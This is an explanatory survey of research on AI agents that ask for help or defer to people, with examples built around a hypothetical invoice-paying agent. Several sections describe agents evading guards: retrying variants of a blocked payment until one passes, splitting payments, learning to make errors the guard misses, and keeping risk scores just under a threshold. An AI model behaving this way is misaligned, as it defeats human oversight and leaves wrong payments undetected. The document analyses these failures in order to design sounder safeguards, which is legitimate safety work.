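Reinforcement learning agents normally have to make mistakes to learn, which is acceptable in a simulation but not when real money or patients are at risk. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study whether an agent can learn on the job without ever making an irreparable mistake.

In each of T rounds, the agent receives an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of its payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

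regret = Π μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μ(xₜ, agent's action).

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

Because the objective is a product, this problem is much harder than ordinary online learning, where the average loss per round only has to shrink towards zero. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, gets 100 of them wrong, and each wrong one has a 5% chance of bankrupting the company. The average chance of bankruptcy per payment is only 0.05%, but the company's chance of surviving them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also approach zero.

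The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answer for one input to other inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one. Formally, if the agent responds to input x with the mentor's action for x′ instead of the mentor's action for x, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

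Even so, the goal is impossible in general. Any agent whose asking rate tends to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some environments, although the mentor never would. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the mentor's answer about one section gives no information about the others.

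Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The similarity assumption limits the average danger of a wrong guess to one in 40,000, but with so many of them, the agent's chance of survival is still less than one in 50,000.

But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the asking rate can tend to zero. A standard measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. The rule "approve payments up to some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit approves the larger of two payments and blocks the smaller. Regret and the asking rate tend to zero if the VC dimension is finite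 and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. They also tend to zero for arbitrary inputs if a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite. Ordinary online learning works under the same conditions.

The algorithm gives a weight to every candidate policy. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. In other rounds, it picks a policy according to the weights. The agent takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has taken the same action on a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor.

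The proof separately bounds the number of mistakes and the danger of each one. The random questions ensure that the agent rarely chooses a different action from the mentor. When it does, it has seen the mentor take that action in a similar case, so the similarity assumption limits the danger. Multiplying the two bounds gives a bound on total regret. As T grows, the algorithm tightens its definition of "similar" just fast enough to bring that bound to zero without asking too often.

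### When actions change what comes next

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it leaves out how the agent's actions affect later situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent cannot leave some states. There, the agent and the mentor run separately from the same starting point, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad state has to match the rewards of a mentor who never entered it.

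The proof first shows that an ordinary learner designed to receive the right action in every round still works if it receives it only in randomly chosen rounds. It then adds requests for help in unfamiliar states, which keeps the risk of catastrophe low. Finally, it shows that any agent with this safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last step works because the agent never uses the payoffs. Its guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including those that measure the chance that the agent and the mentor end up in different states. The agent stays in roughly the same states as the mentor, where its actions are nearly as good as the mentor's. Its average shortfall in reward tends to zero, although the total shortfall can keep growing.

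The guarantee improves very slowly when many features describe each state. With n features, the bound on the number of questions over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for one feature is about 3% of steps after a million steps. For ten features it is 53%, and it falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

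The mentor must follow a fixed policy and answer at once, but doesn't have to be perfect. The agent's safety is measured against the mentor's, so a clerk who approves forged invoices would teach the agent to pay them. The agent also has to observe the whole state and measure the distance between states exactly. This is a serious problem for the invoice agent because a forged invoice may differ from a genuine one by only a few digits in the account number. If the agent measures that as a small difference, it will treat the forgery as familiar and pay without asking.

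### HiL-Bench

Today's agents have tools for asking people questions, but there is no guarantee that they will use them. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents use these tools. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. Human experts planted three to five "blockers" in each task, 1,131 in total. A blocker is a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction that the agent can't resolve alone. For example, a question might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick".

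The agent can call a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. If the agent's question targets a blocker, the tool returns the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The agent discovers most blockers only as it works. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the SQL tasks but not explore the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

The benchmark's main score combines two rates. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

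Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first when given all the missing information and then when given only the tool.

| Model and task type | Full information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
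|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

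The drop looks large partly because an agent fails a task if it misses a single blocker. If an agent has a 61.2% chance of resolving each blocker, independent of the others, and a task has four, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on SQL. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, far below its actual 17.3%, so its successful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

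### Training a model on Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is available only at the end of a task, so they replaced it with a reward that gives feedback on each question. The model gains 0.3 for a question that targets a new blocker and loses 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also gains a reward equal to the share of blockers it found. In a task with four blockers, a successful question therefore adds 0.55, and asking raises the expected reward whenever the question's chance of success exceeds about 15%.

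They trained separate versions on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. Each version also improved on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, though by less. The reward didn't depend on solving the task, so the extra solutions presumably came from better questions. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few test tasks, but the transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than which facts are usually missing from a database query.

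### Newer models and stronger instructions

Models have improved considerably since then. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both task types in Trinh and colleagues' paper, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

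Some newer models scored lower than earlier versions on the same leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, slightly below Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5 at 39.7%. General ability alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the recent gains, and developers may have begun to train for this skill. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so some models may also have been trained on those tasks or similar ones.

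Instructions can change how often an agent asks for help, without any training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark in commercial coding tools. With its normal settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 asked 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7% of tasks. When told that it "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, it asked 4.7 questions and solved 53%. The same instructions raised Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 only to 12%, and the best instructions the researchers found raised it to 15%. Claude Code tended to infer missing facts from the existing code, and forbidding this helped more than demanding questions did. So a company that switches tools can't assume that its old instructions will produce the same asking rate.

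### A colleague who is always right

The simulated colleague answers immediately, never tires and never gives a wrong answer. It rejects about 9% of valid questions as irrelevant, but a real colleague would also sometimes misremember or guess. If a person answered correctly 85% of the time, an agent that asked the right question about all four blockers would get four right answers in 52% of tasks. Training with the simulated colleague doesn't teach an agent when to check an answer or look for the information elsewhere.

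Every task in HiL-Bench also requires help. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can tell when it has no need to ask. An agent trained on such tasks might learn to expect several gaps in every request and ask far too often in ordinary work. Pochampally's DelegationBench includes many scenarios in which the agent should act without asking. A training set would need both kinds of task, in roughly the proportions the agent will meet at work.

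Ask-F1 also doesn't account for how much a question burdens the person answering it or how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent asks n questions about m blockers, and h of the questions each resolve a different blocker, its Ask-F1 is 2h / (n + m). One more question raises the score on average if its chance of success exceeds half the current score. For an agent with an Ask-F1 of 60%, that threshold is 30%, whether the question concerns the name of a spreadsheet column or the destination of a large payment. The invoice agent should ask about a new bank account even if there is only a 1% chance that something is wrong with it, but that habit would lower its score on HiL-Bench.

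## How a deferral rule changes the data it was calibrated on

Companies often set a deferral threshold by replaying logs of an agent that ran without one and counting the harm that each candidate threshold would have let through. But the agent may behave differently once the rule is on, so a threshold that met its target in the logs can miss it in use. This is a policy-induced distribution shift, meaning that the data change because the system's own behavior has changed.

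*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts logged tasks into three groups by what a new deferral rule would do in them. If the rule never intervenes in a task, the log contains the result. If the rule ends the task, the company counts the harm up to that point and decides how bad stopping is. If the rule intervenes and the agent carries on, the log has no record of what would happen next.

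Even for rules that end the task, the log has to record when each harm occurred, because only harm before the stop counts. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, omitting these times raised the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence by a factor of up to 2.5.

### Why the log stops applying

A reviewer's actions can lead to states that the log doesn't contain. Suppose the invoice agent defers because no purchase order fits, and the clerk opens a new one, which the agent can't do itself. The agent then continues from a state in which nobody has tested its confidence scores.

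A blocked agent may also try another route. If the rule stops a payment of 5,000, the agent might split it into two payments of 2,500 or send it through a different tool.

Training can make the errors that the guard misses more common. Suppose the agent gets five in every 100 invoices wrong and the guard blocks four of those payments. If the company later trains the agent to get payments through, training rewards the wrong payment that passed but not the four that were blocked. The agent may then learn to make all five errors in ways the guard misses. Its block rate would fall from 4% to zero, which looks like progress, but wrong payments would rise from 1% to 5%.

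Finally, the company may update the model or its tools. If a new model gives every action a lower risk score, the old threshold blocks fewer actions. Zhao and colleagues warn that a provider can also replace a model without changing its name.

All of this can happen without any change in the invoices. A change in the invoices, such as half the suppliers switching banks in January, makes the old log unreliable whether the rule is on or off. The difference matters because a company can measure how its own agent has changed, but can't calculate what its suppliers will do. Fraudsters partly fit both cases because they are outside the company but respond to its rule. If they learn that invoices under 500 skip review, they will send invoices for 499.

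### Retrying until something passes

In the log, then, the agent pays 5% of invoices wrongly, and the guard would let through one in five of those payments. Replay gives a harm rate of 5% × 0.2 = 1%, which meets the company's limit. In use, the agent responds to each block by trying a variant of the same payment. If every variant independently has a 20% chance of scoring below the threshold, the share of invoices paid wrongly after up to m attempts is

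5% × (1 − 0.8ᵐ).

| Attempts allowed | Invoices paid wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1.80% |
| 3 | 2.44% |
| 4 | 2.95% |
| 10 | 4.46% |
| No limit | 5.00% |

With three retries, harm is about 3%, three times the rate estimated from the log. The guard still blocks four out of five wrong attempts, but the agent now makes more of them. To bring harm back to 1% with four attempts, the guard would have to let through only 5.4% of wrong attempts instead of 20%.

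The result also depends on how the variants' scores are related. If the guard looks only at the bank account, every variant gets the same score and harm stays at 1%. The agent may also give up or correct its mistake instead of retrying. If it retries after only half of the blocks, harm levels off at 1% / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 1.67%, even with no limit on attempts.

Limiting retries reduces the problem. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent that uses up its retries gets a permanent block, and a person receives the full history. With one retry, the invoice company would pay 1.8% of invoices wrongly, and the clerk would receive the 3.2% that the guard blocked twice. Handing over at the first block, as in *G-CARB*, eliminates the problem, but every false alarm then leads to a handoff.

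A company that wants to allow retries can test them without repeating every task. Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 tasks in which an agent ran commands in an isolated environment with nothing blocked. They considered two guards that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They couldn't tell from the log alone whether either guard was acceptable, so they restored each task that a guard would have blocked to its saved state and ran only the remainder. For both guards, this led to the same decision as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent. The method requires saved states that behave like the originals, and its predictions failed when the agent's instructions mentioned the guard.

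A guard's accuracy on single actions may be a poor predictor of its effect on whole tasks. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), the best guard classified 79.9% of 324 proposed computer actions correctly, but in 45 full tasks it reduced unsafe completions only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). New attempts after a block could explain part of this small reduction, but the guard was also much less accurate on actions from these tasks.

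### When the shift is small

Piatrashyn and colleagues set ReDAct's threshold using runs of the small model alone, aiming for an average of five calls to the large model per task. They acknowledge that these calls change the small model's uncertainty at later steps, but describe the effect as "not severe in practice". When the threshold was in use, the average ranged from 2.9 to 3.7 calls on household tasks and from 3.5 to 5.1 on mazes.

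On the household tasks, a version that called the large model at random steps made 2.7 to 3.7 calls, which was about the same shortfall. Its chance of a call was the same at every step, so its total should depend only on how many steps the tasks took. Much of the shortfall therefore probably came from shorter tasks rather than changed uncertainty scores. These figures measure only the number of calls, so they don't show whether a limit on harm would have held.

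The shift in this system is probably small. The large model acts for only one step and chooses from the same list of commands, so it rarely leads to a situation the small model couldn't have reached alone. The system always carries out the large model's choice, so there is no block to work around. Neither model was retrained or replaced during the test.

In general, if the agent and its tools are unchanged, the harm rate in use can exceed the replayed rate by at most the share of tasks in which the rule intervenes and then lets the agent continue. If that share is 0.5%, a replayed harm rate of 1% can rise to at most 1.5%. In the retry example, harm could rise from 1% to 5% because the guard blocked wrong payments on 4% of invoices.

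### Reweighting old data

If a company knows how often the old and new versions of its agent take each action, it can reuse the old data. It gives more weight to the actions that the new version takes more often. With π(a | x) for the probability of action a in situation x,

E_new[loss] = E_old[(π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)) · loss].

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that when a supplier announced a new bank account, the old agent paid immediately 10% of the time and asked the clerk the rest of the time. The new agent pays immediately 60% of the time, so each old payment counts six times. If a tenth of the old payments were wrong, the estimated risk of a wrong immediate payment after such an announcement rises from 1% to 6%.

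The equation is exact if the situations come from the same distribution as before and the old agent had some chance of taking each action the new one might take. Retries break the second condition, because a log without blocks contains no actions that follow a block.

Long tasks cause another problem because the ratios multiply. If the new agent is 10% more likely to take each of the 50 steps in one logged trajectory, that trajectory gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the other 999 trajectories in the log each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is about 85. Opoku and Banahene, who weight past runs by their similarity to the current one, treat a small effective sample size as a warning that the threshold is fragile.

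### Conformal policy control

A company might reweight its data for many versions of an agent and pick the boldest one that looks safe. It would then tend to pick a version whose risk it had underestimated. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, avoid this by making the choice part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is already within the limit α, and a new policy π, whose risk is unknown. They combine the two by capping the likelihood ratio at β:

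π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. In the bank account example, the new agent pays 60% of the time and asks 40%. At β = 1, the cap reduces 60% to 10% and leaves 40% unchanged. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives 20% for paying and 80% for asking. If a tenth of the payments are wrong, the risk is 2%.

To choose β, the method starts near zero and moves upward. At each value it reweights the past data, adds an imaginary case with the worst possible loss, and stops before the estimated risk exceeds α. The expected loss of the next action is then at most

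α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β varies, in relative terms, depending on which single case is left out. With α = 2%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 2.98%, so a strict limit needs a very stable β.

This guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data, and it no longer holds if the mix of invoices changes. It requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them. The company also has to know the probability of each action. For an agent that reasons before it acts, that probability is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced, which is hard to calculate even for a model the company runs itself.

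Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed synthetic sequences, a stand-in for designing molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon violated the constraints. The method kept violations under control, and when the limit on violations was above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it made fewer invalid proposals. A bad proposal wasted only one evaluation, and the experiments didn't include agents that use tools.

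### Calibrating with the rule on

A more direct remedy is to collect the calibration data with the deferral rule already on. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, do this for a small model that can pass steps to a larger one. They run complete tasks under each candidate setting and keep the settings that pass statistical tests on both the average reward and the share of steps deferred. The chosen setting meets both targets with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee covers any new states and retries because the runs include them. It no longer holds if the tasks, models or tools change afterwards.

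This method requires many runs. One of their tests compared 45 settings, which at 150 tasks each would take 6,750 runs, some of them under settings that allow too much harm. Their fallback would also be a bad choice for the invoice agent, because if no setting passes, the small model does every task alone. That keeps deferrals within the limit but may miss the reward target.

A company can avoid trying dangerous settings by starting with a strict threshold and loosening it gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, collect data under the current threshold λ and move to a looser one, λ′, only if

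observed loss at λ′ + statistical margin + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ α.

The last term allows for the change in the data that moving the threshold will cause. Suppose the limit α is 5%, the observed loss is 2% and the statistical margin is 1%. That leaves 2%, so if τ is 0.5, the threshold can move by up to 0.04. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays at or below α under every threshold used. This guarantee requires τ to be at least as large as the data's true sensitivity to the threshold, which is usually unknown. In a simulation where loan applicants adjusted their applications to get automatic approval, the loss stayed within the limit when τ was large enough.

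Retries may break the sensitivity assumption. If the agent's usual second attempt has a risk score of 0.71, raising the highest permitted score from 0.70 to 0.72 could let all those attempts through. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also relies on such a bound, which it adds to a safety margin whenever the policy changes.

### Certifying thresholds while the agent changes

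*Conformal Selective Acting* describes a method that lets the model keep learning during use. For each candidate threshold, it keeps a running score that starts at 1 and works like a gambler's winnings from betting that the threshold is safe. Whenever the threshold would accept an output, the method multiplies the score by

1 − b · (w − α),

where w is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, and b is the size of the bet. With α = 5% and b = 0.5, a right output multiplies the score by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525. If a threshold is unsafe, its score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system uses the loosest threshold whose score has reached its target. With 15 candidates and δ = 5%, the target is 600, which takes 260 right outputs in a row. One wrong output cancels about 26 right ones.

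With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among released outputs stays below α plus an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of outputs released. This bound holds throughout use. Unlike CORA's guarantee, it limits the conditional risk.

The method assumes that the model changes only between rounds, that looser thresholds have error rates at least as high as stricter ones, and that a safe threshold stays safe, apart from the drift allowance. If training teaches the agent to exploit cases the guard misses, a threshold certified earlier may remain in use after it has become unsafe. A variant of the method discards all certificates at fixed intervals, but then needs about 100 to 400 rounds to certify thresholds again.

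In five live tests, four models answered exam, legal and mathematics questions and trained after each round on answers that an automatic checker had accepted. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 100 replays of these data, and the system released at least half of its answers. In 16 further tests with the questions arranged to cause trouble, the error rate again stayed within the limit, but the system released no answers in nine of them.

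The method needs a verdict on every round, including rounds where the system withheld its output, because only the withheld rounds provide evidence about looser thresholds. For the invoice agent, somebody would have to find out whether blocked payments were genuine. If a company checks only released outputs, the guarantee holds but the threshold can't loosen. Checking a random tenth of all rounds also preserves the guarantee, but certification may take up to ten times as long. The verdicts also define what counts as an error. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, the method counts it as right, and the next round of training makes similar answers more likely.

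## Learning from outcomes that were never observed

To find out whether the agent was right to defer a payment, the company would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had paid. Let Y(act) be the result if the agent acts alone and Y(defer) the result if it defers. The gain from deferring is

Y(defer) − Y(act).

Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes. Each case has both, but the company sees only one, because the agent can't both pay an invoice and hold it back. The result the company doesn't see is called the counterfactual outcome.

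### What each choice reveals

When a system answers questions, deferring is often the only way to learn the correct answer. In Saketos and colleagues' queue model, for example, nobody checks the answers the model gives on its own. When an agent takes actions, the outcome is usually observed only if it acts. If the agent pays an invoice, the company eventually finds out whether a supplier complains, but if the agent holds the payment, the company may never learn whether the money would have gone to a thief.

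A reviewer's verdict is a different kind of label from either of these. Suppose the good clerk, who catches 90% of wrong payments and blocks 3% of right ones, reviews 1,000 payments of which ten are wrong. The clerk blocks nine wrong payments and about 30 right ones, so roughly three quarters of the blocked payments were fine. An agent that learns from these verdicts learns to predict the clerk's decisions, including the mistakes. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a guard that either executes each proposed action, asks the user or refuses. The paper uses a standard training method and identifies the difficulty as producing labels that match the decisions a guard should make.

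Real outcomes are imperfect labels too. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. If the bank happens to stop a payment to a forged account, the company loses nothing, but the agent should still have asked first. Such luck averages out over thousands of payments, but not over the few largest ones. The recorded outcome may also be a stand-in for the real one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses courts that use re-arrest to measure reoffending. The invoice company might similarly count a payment as correct if nobody complains within 90 days.

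### The selective labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and we can observe whether the defendant returns for the court date only if the judge grants release. Judges release the people they consider safe, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

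The simplest response is to learn only from the accepted cases, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes as the naive solution. This can lock in an early mistake. Suppose the invoice agent tries a new kind of action, such as merging duplicate supplier records, and two of its first three attempts fail. The estimated failure rate is 67%, so the company's rule withholds all such actions. Each month the company re-estimates the rate from the same three attempts and concludes that the rule is right. But the true rate might be 10%, and if 50 kinds of action had that rate, one or two would probably start this badly by chance.

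In question answering, the opposite mistake can persist. If the model's first few reviewed answers happen to be right, the system stops deferring and never discovers that it has overestimated the model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that estimated accuracy from the plain average of past reviews. Over 100 runs on one set of mathematics questions, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that deferred least had the highest regret. Their main algorithm prevents this by using deliberately low estimates of accuracy.

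The same pessimism would make the problem worse for actions, because an agent that assumes the highest plausible failure rate stops acting and so stops learning. To keep collecting outcomes, it would have to be optimistic and keep acting until the evidence showed a danger. That may be sensible for merging records but would be reckless for payments.

### Using differences between reviewers

Differences in leniency between reviewers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Contraction, a method from Lakkaraju and colleagues, starts with the cases that the most lenient reviewer approved. Suppose two clerks each receive 1,000 randomly assigned invoices. The lenient clerk approves 950, including 20 that turn out to be wrong, and the strict clerk approves 850, including 12 that are wrong. The company takes the lenient clerk's 950 and removes the 100 that the agent considers riskiest. If eight wrong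 invoices remain, the agent's ranking has done better than the strict clerk at the same approval rate, leaving chance aside. The method can't evaluate the 50 invoices that the lenient clerk refused.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. A model that was stricter than the loan officers was easy to check, because repayment records showed whether its extra refusals were justified. When the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check.

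For such cases, D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose a new agent would pay 960 of every 1,000 invoices. In a randomized trial, an experienced clerk approves 900 genuine and 2 forged invoices of those 960, and a novice approves 880 genuine and 8 forged ones. The experienced clerk's results alone imply that between 2 and 60 are forged, and the novice's imply between 8 and 80. Together they narrow the range to between 8 and 60, because at least 8 must be forged and at least 900 genuine.

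This reasoning assumes that the result of a payment doesn't depend on who approved it or on decisions about other invoices. That may be false if one successful forgery attracts more. The method also treats the result of a refusal as known, but often it isn't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that many arguments about cash bail concern what bail does to the defendant. Likewise, a supplier whose invoice the agent holds back may halt deliveries.

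### Executing a few withheld actions at random

The most direct way to learn about withheld actions is to carry some of them out. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 matches between invoices and purchase orders, and a clerk can easily undo a wrong match. Under the company's rule, the agent makes 800 of the matches and withholds 200. The company picks 10 of the 200 at random and executes them, and 2 fail. That suggests a failure rate of 20%, or 40 failures among the 200. But with so few trials, the 95% interval runs from about 5 failures to about 111.

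This calculation is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. Each withheld match had a 5% chance of execution, so each one executed stands for 1 / 0.05 = 20. In general, if eᵢ is the probability that the company executes action i, then

estimated failures = Σ (failureᵢ / eᵢ),

where the sum runs over the executed actions and failureᵢ is 1 if the action failed and 0 if it didn't. The other 800 matches were certain to go ahead, so each counts once. If 16 of them failed, the estimate for all 1,000 is 16 + 2 × 20 = 56. The probabilities can also differ. The company might execute matches that are easy to undo 10% of the time and awkward ones 2% of the time, but then a single failure among the awkward ones would add 50 to the estimate.

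Suppose a right match is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 30 to repair. The company should then execute withheld matches if fewer than 25% of them fail. The estimated failure rate of 20% is below this limit, but the interval extends above it. Even if the company had executed 100 of the 200 matches and 20 had failed, the margin of error would be about 5.6 percentage points, still slightly too wide to rule out a rate above 25%. The company would need to keep collecting outcomes for several months.

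*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites a result that the best policy can be learned from past data if the existing policy already explores at random. For irreversible actions, that exploration does too much harm. If the ten actions were payments with a 20% chance of going to a thief, executing them would lose 1,920 on average and still leave the wide interval above. If the action were publishing patients' records, no estimate would justify even one trial. But if the company never executes such actions, eᵢ is zero and the formula has no outcomes to weight, however long the log grows.

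It is safe to send the clerk a random share of the payments the agent would have made alone, but this gives information only about those payments, not the ones the agent's rule holds back.

### Measuring whether deferral helped

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, ask how much accuracy a system gains by handing cases to a person. If the system also saves the model's answer for each deferred case, and someone later establishes the right answer, both potential outcomes are known. The gain on the deferred cases is then the person's accuracy minus the model's.

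They evaluated seven deferral methods on five datasets and looked most closely at the best method for each. On messages labelled for hate speech, deferral raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the tenth of cases the model did not handle. Overall accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so the usual comparison can hide a large effect. On photographs of galaxies, deferral brought no statistically clear gain, and the estimates were negative when the model handled less than 70% of cases. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points but had no clear effect for female patients.

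When an agent hands off a decision, it can easily record the action it would have taken. Scoring that action is harder because its consequences never occurred and there may be no right answer to compare it with.

When the model's answers on deferred cases are missing, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the invoice agent pays alone when it estimates the risk at 0.25% and asks the clerk at 0.27%. These payments are nearly alike, so a difference in their results measures the effect of review at that point. The company could use this estimate to decide whether to move the threshold slightly, but not whether to review payments with a 5% risk. The method also assumes that, apart from any effect of review, results change smoothly across the threshold. An agent could violate this assumption by learning to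 keep its risk scores just below the threshold. On the real datasets, most of these local estimates were too imprecise to show an effect, and measuring an effect on errors as rare as one in 400 would require a very large sample.

### Learning complementary policies from past decisions

Many companies already have years of human decisions with their results. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, use such a log to train both an automated policy and a router that chooses between the policy and a person. They first estimate π₀(a | x), the probability that the person took action a in situation x. With r for the recorded reward, C for the cost of the person's time, π for the new policy and d(x) for the probability of sending a case to the person, they maximize

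Σ [ d(xᵢ) · (rᵢ − C) + (1 − d(xᵢ)) · (π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)) · rᵢ ].

The first term is what the person earned. The second uses inverse-probability weighting to estimate what the new policy would have earned.

In one test, the log came from five people who had labelled sentences from biomedical papers. When each human decision reduced the reward by 0.1, training the policy and the router together earned a total reward of 239.7, compared with 231.2 for the automated policy alone and 220.3 for the people alone. Training them one after the other earned 231.0. When the reduction was 0.3, using people no longer helped. Gao and colleagues built the log from data in which every correct label was known, so they could check the rewards missing from the log, which an ordinary company couldn't do.

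Like any method that reweights old data, this one handles actions that never appear in the log poorly. They add nothing to the sum, so the method in effect gives them a reward of zero. Rewards in these tests ranged from 0 to 1, so untried actions looked bad. For the invoice agent, where a wrong payment is worth −1,000, the same omission would make an untried payment look safe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the log contains everything the experts knew.

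Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that actions experts never take are bad ones. The resulting error is no larger than the experts' own mistakes in those cases. This assumption is reasonable if the clerk never pays invoices from companies that don't exist. It is less reasonable if the clerk avoids an action only out of habit, because the agent would learn the habit too.

### What the clerk knew and the log doesn't show

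Gao and colleagues also assume that the log records everything that influenced both the person's choice and the result. Suppose, as before, that 30 of 100 invoices announcing new bank accounts are forged, and that the clerk has spoken by phone to half of the suppliers. The clerk pays those suppliers' 50 invoices, one of which is forged, and blocks the other 50, 29 of which are forged.

If the log omits the phone calls, the clerk appears to have paid half of a uniform group. Each payment then gets a weight of two, and the estimate is that 2 of the 100 invoices are forged instead of the correct 30. An agent that relied on this estimate would pay invoices far too readily. A longer log would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data still give a range for some losses when the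 decision-maker may have seen more than the log records. Its exact estimates require that no such hidden information matters and that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance.

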